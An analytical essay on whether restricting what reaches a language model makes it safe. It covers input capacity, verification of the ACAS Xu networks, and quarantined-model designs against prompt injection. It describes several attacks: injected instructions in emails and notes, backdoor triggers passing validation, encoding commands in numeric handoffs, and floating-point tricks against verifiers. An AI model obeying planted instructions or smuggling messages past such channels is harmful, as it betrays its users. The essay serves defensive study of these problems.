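# Limits of narrowing the input channel as an argument for model safety

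## The argument and the two things it assumes

Narrowing the input channel of an AI model means restricting the information that can reach it while it runs. A bank might offer its customers a menu of eight questions instead of letting them type freely. A company might put an assistant on an internal network so that only staff can write to it. The designer of a system built from several models might let one model pass the others only a yes or a no. Programmers have long checked what users submit to ordinary software. They have more reason to do so with language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to text), because these models accept any text and nobody can test them on every possible text.

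OpenAI and Google both recommend narrowing the input channel. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice for programmers who build on its models, suggests limiting how much users can type, preferring material from trusted sources, and using validated dropdown fields, which "can be more secure than allowing open-ended text inputs". Google's *Safety guidance* for its Gemini models similarly suggests letting users choose only from a list of prompts. Both companies claim only that a narrow input is safer than a wide one, but researchers sometimes go further. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) propose turning untrusted text into numbers, yes/no values and menu choices before it reaches the model that takes actions, and they argue that this makes one class of attack impossible.

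The strong form of the argument is a short proof. Let X be the permitted set, meaning the inputs the designers intend the model to receive.

1. Only inputs in X reach the model.
2. The model behaves acceptably on every x in X.
3. Therefore the model behaves acceptably in use.

The first line is the input premise and the second is the response premise. The conclusion follows from them, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt at least one of the premises. Making one premise easier to establish also makes the other harder. If X contains every possible text, the input premise is automatically true, but the response premise is practically impossible to establish. As X shrinks, the designers have fewer inputs to check but more to keep out.

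### What counts as input

The input premise covers the whole input channel, which is every route by which information reaches a model while it runs: text the user types, retrieved documents, results from other software, stored memory, and the model's own earlier output.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The prompt is the text the model receives and continues or answers. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at one time, and Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* includes the text the model generates in that amount. Everything else that shapes the answer is in the weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

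Developers rarely write each prompt from scratch. They write a template, which is a fixed text with slots called template fields, and software fills each field with a value such as a name, a date or the title of a complaint. Anthropic lists the usual values as what the user typed, retrieved documents, the user's account history and results from other tools. A customer who types into one small box on a web page may therefore be supplying a small fraction of the prompt.

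The fraction shrinks further with an agent, a model that acts over several steps by using tools, which are functions outside the model that do things like send mail or run a command. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model receives the conversation so far and requests a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model as a single string. By the tenth step, the user's original request may be one line among pages of search results and file contents.

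That single string is the root cause of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its assigned task. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the software joins trusted and untrusted text into one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user directly tricks the model into producing something it should refuse.

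In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model will read instead of typing it to the model directly. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The user's request was harmless, so replacing the text box with a menu would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* still describes resistance to such attacks as a hard, open problem.

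### Counting the outputs

The best case for a narrow channel is a counting argument. A channel that carries n bits can deliver at most 2^n distinct messages. If a model is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), has no memory, and receives nothing else, each message leads to exactly one output. The model can therefore produce at most 2^n different outputs, and fewer if some messages lead to the same one.

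Computer security researchers have used this count for years. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) measures how much a program function can leak by its capacity in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outputs the function can produce.

The bank's menu has eight items, which carry log2 8 = 3 bits, so the model has at most eight outputs. A member of staff can run all eight, read them and approve or reject each one. For text-only answers, this review settles the response premise. It also makes the model nearly redundant, since the bank could store the approved texts and serve those. OpenAI recommends something close to this where possible, such as sending a customer to the best-matching support article instead of generating a new answer.

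If a free-text field of 256 characters replaces the menu, a user can enter about 73 tokens at Anthropic's average, or a short paragraph. With the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, the field allows roughly 2 × 10^506 different strings, or about 1,682 bits. Most of them are gibberish, but an attacker doesn't have to write good English. At 128 characters the field still carries 841 bits, and even a field of exactly three characters allows 857,375 strings, more than a person will read. A length limit may well make attacks harder to write, which seems to be OpenAI's reason for recommending one, but it doesn't make it practical to read every possible free-text input.

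| Input | Capacity | Most outputs a deterministic, memoryless model can give |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 bit | 2 |
| Menu of eight | 3 bits | 8 |
| Three typed characters | about 19.7 bits | 857,375 |
| 256 typed characters | about 1,682 bits | about 2 × 10^506 |

For some small networks with a few numerical inputs, a program can check a large set of outputs without anyone reading them all, by proving that a property holds over the whole input range.

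### What weakens the count

Language models are not usually deterministic. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same menu item can therefore lead to a great many outputs.

In an extreme case, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the fixed text that normally comes before a user's message. Because this input never varied, it carried zero bits, and a deterministic model would have produced only one output. By sampling repeatedly, the researchers had the model generate 4 million user instructions, and then had it answer them.

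To turn the randomness off, developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

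The cause was traffic on the server, which processes many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and this changes the rounding errors. Other users' requests were in effect a further input, which a menu does not control. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A developer can therefore make the count hold by accepting slower processing.

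Without that step, the response premise becomes a statement about rates. Suppose one menu item goes wrong once in 10,000 runs. A tester who reads 100 answers to that item has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs for that item, and 240,000 for the menu of eight. Automatic grading makes this feasible, but it is a different task from reading eight answers, and the result depends on the grader.

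Designers can also limit the model's output. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a deterministic gate between a language model and its tools that passes only actions on a declared list. This caps the number of distinct actions that can get through, however random the model is. The cap does not limit what each permitted action does in the world.

The count also weakens if the model remembers earlier inputs. After k calls of n bits each, it has received kn bits, and the ceiling on the number of possible next outputs rises to 2^(kn). Ten choices from the menu of eight amount to 30 bits, or 1,073,741,824 possible histories. Jacob and colleagues guard against a related problem. They allow lists of numbers but cap their length to prevent what they call decoding attacks, in which a long enough run of harmless values could presumably spell out a message.

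Feeding a deterministic model's output back to it doesn't increase the number of possible runs if nothing else enters. Eight starting choices lead to eight possible runs, however long each one is. With sampling, every random draw becomes part of the next input, so chance variations accumulate from step to step. With tools, each result can bring in text from outside. In all these cases, the second input is no longer a menu item, so X has to include whatever the model might write to itself. Designers who think of X as "the eight options" tend to leave this out.

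### The count and the content

Even where the count holds exactly, it limits how many outputs are possible, not what they contain. Three bits of input can select among eight very long documents or eight sequences of commands, with the weights supplying the text. For example, a person who answers "yes" when an agent asks whether to delete a customer database sends only one bit, but that bit can cause the deletion.

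The Magpie experiment is also relevant, because the models produced instructions without any request from a user. In the data from the larger of the two models that Xu and colleagues used, over half of the instructions were requests for information, and others concerned creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. All of this content came from training. The researchers suspect that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they were trained on. When they ran a safety classifier over the data, it marked less than 1 per cent as potentially harmful. That is reassuring about Llama-3-Instruct, but it is a result of the model's training, and measuring the input channel could not have revealed it.

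### Three ways to narrow

The phrase "restricted input" covers three quite different restrictions, and they support the two premises unequally.

Narrowing by type or size limits the form of the input, for example to a choice from a menu, a date, a whole number between 0 and 10, or text up to a maximum length. Ordinary code can check exactly whether an input is in X, and if X is small enough, someone can test every input in it. The type needs a bound, though, because a whole number with no upper limit can be arbitrarily long. Connections between models that carry only such fixed kinds of value are called typed channels.

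Narrowing by source restricts where input may come from, for example to staff or an approved document library. The set of permitted inputs remains enormous, because staff can write anything. The restriction gives designers a reason to think that nobody is attacking, but they still need the model to behave well on ordinary text. Costa and colleagues, whose defence relies on tracking which data came from trusted sources, point out that even when all the data is trusted, models can misread the user's intention or make needless tool calls, with consequences that can resemble those of an attack.

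Narrowing by content means trying to admit harmless text and block the rest. Google suggests word blocklists for simple situations and trained classifiers that label each prompt with potential harms. Deciding whether an input belongs to X is then a judgement, usually made by another imperfect model, so the input premise holds only some of the time. Willison is deeply suspicious of commercial filters that advertise a 95 per cent catch rate. He considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

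### How the argument fails

One way the input premise can fail is that designers restrict the channel they have in mind, but harmful text arrives through another. Willison's example is an assistant with access to its owner's email. Anyone who knows the address can write to the assistant, so limits on what the owner can type don't limit everything the model reads.

The input premise can fail in a second way, when a field accepts more than the designers intended. The template has a slot for a customer's name, and the designers expect something like "Maria Lopez". But the software accepts any string, so a customer can enter a paragraph of instructions, and the template pastes it into the prompt. Sometimes the slot was too wide from the start. Sometimes a programmer widened it later for a good reason, such as to allow long names or add an "other, please specify" option, and nobody rechecked the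 safety argument.

Even if the input premise holds, the argument can fail because of tendencies the model acquired in training. Google warns developers that innocuous inputs can produce harmful output, such as a racist description in response to a plain request to describe a person of a particular ethnicity. A backdoor is a more deliberate case, in which the tendency stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a date, appears in the input. If the trigger is a valid value for a legitimate field, validation will pass it, and someone will find the backdoor only by testing that value or examining the model itself.

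## An aircraft network with five numerical inputs

ACAS Xu is an experimental system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. It is a popular test case for programs that prove properties of a network over its whole input range.

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that simulation is not enough for a neural network, because faults can lie between the simulated cases. Their program, also called Reluplex, checks the cases in between as well.

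### Seven quantities, five inputs

The system uses seven quantities. Five vary continuously: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the system's previous advice. The previous advice has five possible values, and the developers reduced the time to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the five continuous inputs.

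Each network produces five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The input premise is unusually easy to enforce here because ordinary code can check each of the five inputs with two comparisons. For example, the permitted distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, and the aircraft's own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. The set X is the five-dimensional box formed by the five ranges.

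The code cannot check whether a reading is accurate. If a faulty sensor reports 5,000 feet when the intruder is 500 feet away, the value is still within the allowed input range, and any proof covers only the network's response to 5,000 feet.

### On, off and the search between them

Each network has 300 internal units in six layers of 50. A unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Every unit is therefore either on or off. Once all 300 settings are fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can determine whether any input in the box produces a given kind of output. But 300 units have 2^300 possible settings, or about 2 × 10^90.

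An invented network with two units shows how a search can avoid most of this work. Its only input is a distance d between 0 and 10. Unit A computes max(0, d − 4), unit B computes max(0, 6 − d), and the output is A + B. Suppose the designers want to prove that the output never exceeds 7. Each unit can reach 6 on its own, so simply adding the two maximums gives a limit of 12, which is too loose. Splitting into cases gives a better answer:

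| Unit A | Unit B | Distances where this happens | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | 6 to 10 | d − 4 | 6 |
| off | on | 0 to 4 | 6 − d | 6 |
| off | off | none | | |

The two units can't both be off, because d would have to be at most 4 and at least 6. In the other three cases the output never exceeds 6, so the property holds for every distance in the range, including fractional distances that nobody tested. The same table would disprove the claim that the output is always at least 3, since a distance of 5 gives 2.

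If the permitted distances run only from 7 to 10, unit A's sum is always positive and unit B's is always negative. Narrowing the input therefore simplifies the proof, which no longer has to be split into cases and becomes a single linear problem.

Reluplex searches the box for an input that violates the property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds. For each unit it keeps two values, one before ReLU and one after, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent while the simplex method adjusts the other values. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit's values five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere, which often determines whether other units are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was enough to resolve the rest.

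The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. On the aircraft networks, however, the shortcut made a large difference. In a preliminary test of eight simple queries, with four hours allowed for each, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Ten properties

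The researchers then tested ten properties that the networks should have. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | held on 41 networks, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst score | held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
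| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | held on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | held on 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | held on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | held on 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | unfinished on 1 | |
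| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | failed on 1 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | held on 1 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | held on 1 | 5.5 |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five unfinished searches. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

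The researchers decided that the behaviour behind the 35 failures of property 2, by contrast, was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The proof method had worked, but only people could judge that the property was stricter than they wanted.

The boxes in these properties are also much smaller than X. Property 3, for example, covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and heading almost directly back, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Its volume is about one 40-millionth of the full box. Only Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and Reluplex did not finish checking it.

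### From one answer to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single answer, but avoiding a collision takes many. The system gives new advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the next distance and angles. The previous advice also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. The system's output is thus part of its input channel, and a proof about one answer doesn't establish that the aircraft will stay apart.

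Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run it on each one that matters. This method works for a network of any size or design, as long as the grid is coarse enough to keep the number of cases manageable.

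The search runs backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. For each small group of these states, the program computes where the aircraft were one second earlier, keeps only the positions from which the network would have given the advice in question, and repeats the step. If no earlier positions remain, nothing can lead to that group of near-collisions. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found an ordinary encounter that ends in a near-collision.

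Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, the program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the encounter was still unsafe when they replayed it without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the researchers restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second, they again found an unsafe encounter in the original system.

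Random testing would probably have missed some of these. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

The proof for fast aircraft covers only the rounded system. To rely on it, engineers would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft, which would narrow the input further in a way ordinary code can enforce. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certifiers and would usually reduce performance slightly. They also note that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

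### Proofs for exact arithmetic

The network's floating-point arithmetic also rounds, much more finely, after each operation, but verification programs usually treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference.

They used small image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify, which is meant to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter its classification. They darkened an image until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake, and adjusted the result by tiny random amounts, at most 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In 82 of 320 trials, the network misclassified the resulting image, although the proof had ruled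 out such an error.

The trials covered 64 images and five implementations of the same calculations. On the harder of the two image collections, the attack succeeded on 6 of 32 images with one implementation and on 25 with another. The implementations differ in their rounding errors. Rounding differences also made answers vary with server traffic in Thinking Machines' test.

Reluplex is open to the same objection. It measures its rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The practical danger for an aircraft is probably small when a property holds by a wide margin, since Jia and Rinard had to look for images for which the property barely held. But Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving slightly more than necessary, because nobody has shown how large the margin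 must be. For a proof to be sound, it has to bound the rounding errors of the specific software and chip that will run the network, or the network has to use numbers coarse enough to make the arithmetic exact.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification programs have become much faster since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. One of its standard tests uses the ACAS Xu properties and now has 186 combinations of network and property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186, within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The set includes property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle. One of the three programs is Vibecheck, whose developers used Anthropic's Claude to write most of it over two months.

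Network size alone is a poor guide to what these programs can do. The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set by training), compared with about 13,000 in each aircraft network. But the properties for image classifiers typically concern small changes to one picture, and a proof about that picture doesn't cover any others. Tests that cover every permitted combination of input values tend to involve networks with few inputs. One such set has 12 problems about controllers with two to six inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three programs solved all 12.

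The leading program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. The researchers who propose the problems choose how hard they are, so this isn't a success rate for neural networks in general. The same program settled 38 of the 60 problems in a set that uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify but includes many deliberately hard problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural network verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats the description.

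The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the leading program did so only once. The organisers tightened their rules on rounding, so a counterexample now counts as fully correct only if it exactly violates the property when they run the network in a fixed software environment.

### Why text is different

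With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different ten-token inputs. Running a model on all of them at a billion inputs per second would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

The number of possible inputs does not fully explain the difficulty, however. The aircraft networks use 32-bit numbers, and the permitted ranges contain roughly 2 × 10^44 combinations of the five inputs. That is also far too many to run one by one, yet a verifier can determine whether a property holds for all of them in under two minutes. It can do this because the inputs are ordered quantities (a distance of 5,001 feet lies between 5,000 and 5,002) and the network is a single linear formula over most small regions, so one calculation covers an enormous number of inputs.

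Tokens have no natural order, unlike the values of the aircraft network's five inputs. Entries 20,000 and 20,001 in a vocabulary may be pieces of unrelated words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can set a range for each number, which together form a box. But a box large enough to hold the whole vocabulary consists almost entirely of points that match no token, and a property can fail at one of those points even if it holds for every real text. Language models also multiply values computed from one part of the text by values computed from another, so the problem would stay nonlinear even if every unit were fixed as on or off.

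Researchers have made progress by checking only small ranges of input values. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The checks aim to certify that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing a particular input shift slightly. In the paper's main test, with shifts of up to 0.002, the method certified 54 per cent of inputs, but some certificates were wrong. Doubling the basic error allowance, instead of multiplying it by 1.5, removed all the wrong certificates that the researchers had detected but cut the share of inputs certified to 40 per cent. Even a correct certificate covers only one text and nearby numerical values, which may not correspond to any other text.

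In the competition's own language test, separate software first turns a sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier does not check the language model, only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts those numbers into two classes. Each box encloses a set of rewordings that the researchers generated for one sentence. If a user words the sentence differently, it may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

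Finally, verification requires a property that can be computed. For the aircraft network, "acceptable" meant that one score was lower than another, and the researchers still had to reconsider property 2. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmful advice from a model that writes paragraphs.

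## Agents that receive untrusted text only as numbers, yes/no answers or menu choices

Nobody can prove that a language model responds acceptably to every possible text, so several research groups have tried to keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that acts. In their designs, one language model reads the text and another uses the tools. The first can send the second only numbers, yes/no answers or choices from a preset list. These typed channels make it much easier to enforce the safety argument's assumption about which inputs the acting model receives.

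### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the basic design. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes messages between the models.

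Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

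The privileged model has handled the email without reading it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it cannot delete anything, though it can still write a false summary.

This works as long as the plan is the same whatever the email contains. If the user wants a reply only to urgent emails, the privileged model needs some information about the text. Willison allowed one exception for such cases: when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Later designers turned this exception into a method. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model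 would undo the protection.

### The right type and the wrong value

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in Willison's design and published a successor, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the document goes there even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed. Checking the value's type would not help, since the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

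In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program before either model reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. A policy for the mail tool might allow recipients from the user's contacts and require the user's approval for any others. Writing the plan first protects the sequence of actions from untrusted data, and the policies are meant to protect the values used in those actions.

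### One bit of influence

Costa and colleagues made the type of a value part of the security policy. In their system, FIDES, the privileged model chooses one step at a time, so it sometimes needs to know what a tool returned. The software labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, the software hides it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

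To learn something about the hidden text, the privileged model asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the form of the answer. The software restricts the quarantined model to tokens that fit that form and adds the form to the answer's label. Costa and colleagues rank the forms by capacity, from a true/false value up to a choice from a list and then free text. A policy can therefore permit a sensitive action that depends on untrusted text if the text has had only one bit of influence.

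In one example, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers "true". The privileged model reads that answer and has the quarantined model put the meeting details into a second variable. That variable goes to the calendar tool without the privileged model reading it.

The single bit measures only the emails' influence on the decision to create an event. The date and the guests still come from the email, so a hostile sender can influence much of what appears in the calendar. The label also doesn't reflect how many questions were asked. Combining two true/false labels gives another true/false label, so 20 yes/no answers about one email can carry 20 bits while the label stays the same. To set a limit in bits, a designer would also have to count the questions.

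Costa and colleagues left the restriction on answer types out of their own tests, because most of the tasks did not need it. The tests do show what the rest of the system achieves and costs. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. The price appears in the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

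| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the policies cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84 to 42 per cent. Under the same policies, FIDES scored 8 points higher than the ordinary agent, and 16 points higher when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some failures came from the model confusing variable names, which better models do less often. Many others were on tasks that the policies are supposed to block.

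### Three agents with typed channels

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea that FIDES left aside. Their quarantined model can pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and items from a list the designer vetted in advance. They call the set of values it passes on a "handoff". They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary agent that reads everything.

The first agent shops online. Customer reviews are useful evidence about a product, but anyone can write one. In the test, the attacker tried to stop the agent from buying the product it would otherwise have chosen. The quarantined model gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent chooses a product using the median of each score and the number of reviews.

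The second agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to get private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a list of suggested one-hour slots. The privileged agent compares the slots with the calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting. It never reads any request for private details, so it can't act on one. The location and purpose of the meeting are passed in a variable that it cannot read.

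The third agent fixes software bugs using reports that anyone can submit. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code, and returns a bug category, the expected size of the fix, and a list of code regions identified by file number and line numbers. A separate planner, which sees only this handoff and a clean copy of the code, writes three possible plans. A judge model that has read the report picks one and returns only its number. The privileged agent then writes the fix from the handoff and the chosen plan.

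| Agent | Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed | Task success, ordinary | Task success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

In the first two rows, the protected agent succeeded on only three more of 500 shopping requests and one more of 100 meetings, so the protection does not appear to have reduced performance there. In the third row, the ordinary agent fixed 123 of 180 bugs and the protected one fixed 81, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to losing the wording of the bug reports, which often explains what is wrong in a way that a category and some line numbers do not.

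The researchers reply that 45 per cent is still substantial, close to the 48 per cent that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored without protection, and that stronger models will narrow the gap. But the current model scores 68 per cent without protection, so its users still lose 23 percentage points. The researchers also needed considerable trial and error to find a workable handoff for this agent.

The zeros follow from the design, and the researchers measured them mainly to confirm that the software worked as intended. They apply only to the channel the researchers closed. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description. If sellers write their own descriptions, a hostile seller could put instructions there, and the typed channel for reviews would not block them.

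### How much gets through

The test calendar covers a week of seven days with nine one-hour slots each, 63 in all, so a single suggested slot carries about 6 bits (log2 63). A list of five slots carries about 30 bits.

The bug report handoff is much larger. Suppose the code consists of 4,000 files of 2,000 lines each, and the quarantined model names five regions:

| Part of the handoff | Possible values | Bits |
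|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Size of fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File, for each region | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| Role of the region, such as "suspected bug" or "test" | 8 | 3.0 |
| First and last line, for each region | 2,001,000 | 20.9 |
| Total with five regions | | about 187 |

The judge's choice among three plans adds another 1.6 bits. With a 95-character keyboard, 187 bits equal about 28 typed characters, enough for a short instruction.

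Low capacity therefore can't fully explain why the design works. Any text can be encoded as a number if the sender and the receiver agree on a code, and language models know many common codes. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain a command, because a command needs free text, but they acknowledge the risk by capping the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks. In the calendar and bug-fixing agents, the quarantined model chooses the length of the list, up to whatever cap applies.

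For the larger handoffs, most of the protection probably comes from how the privileged model reads the values. For example, when it receives 1,482 under the heading "first line", it looks at line 1,482. Nothing in its task suggests that the line numbers might encode a message. This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about the model's behaviour, so it belongs to the response premise. The tests don't establish it, because the researchers added the same plain-English instruction to every bug report and did not try to encode an instruction in the numbers.

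A number can also point to text. The privileged agent reads the lines of code specified in the handoff, including comments, so 36 bits can direct it to a passage of any length. Jacob and colleagues treat the code as trusted, but in a project that stores sample data or documents from outside contributors, the quarantined model could direct the privileged agent to text that an attacker wrote earlier.

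When each source has its own narrow channel, an attacker who controls one source can do less than the total bit count would allow. The shopping agent's two scores per review have 121 combinations, or about 7 bits, but one reviewer does not control the median. If four honest reviews give support scores of 3, 6, 8 and 9, a fifth review can move the median only between 6 and 8. Willison describes a similar agent that looks for this month's invoices. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. With 50 files the answers carry 50 bits in total, but whoever wrote one of the files controls only one of those bits, and can at most get that file wrongly included or left out.

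### False answers and harmful branches

A quarantined model that an attacker has taken over can still return false values of the permitted types. It can score a dangerous product 10 out of 10 or send a bug-fixing agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude such attacks from their definition of prompt injection, on the grounds that the agent is still doing the task its user set, though they acknowledge that false values can make it less useful. The exclusion matters a good deal for a claim of safety, because an agent that is still doing its task can harm the user, for example by buying the wrong medicine.

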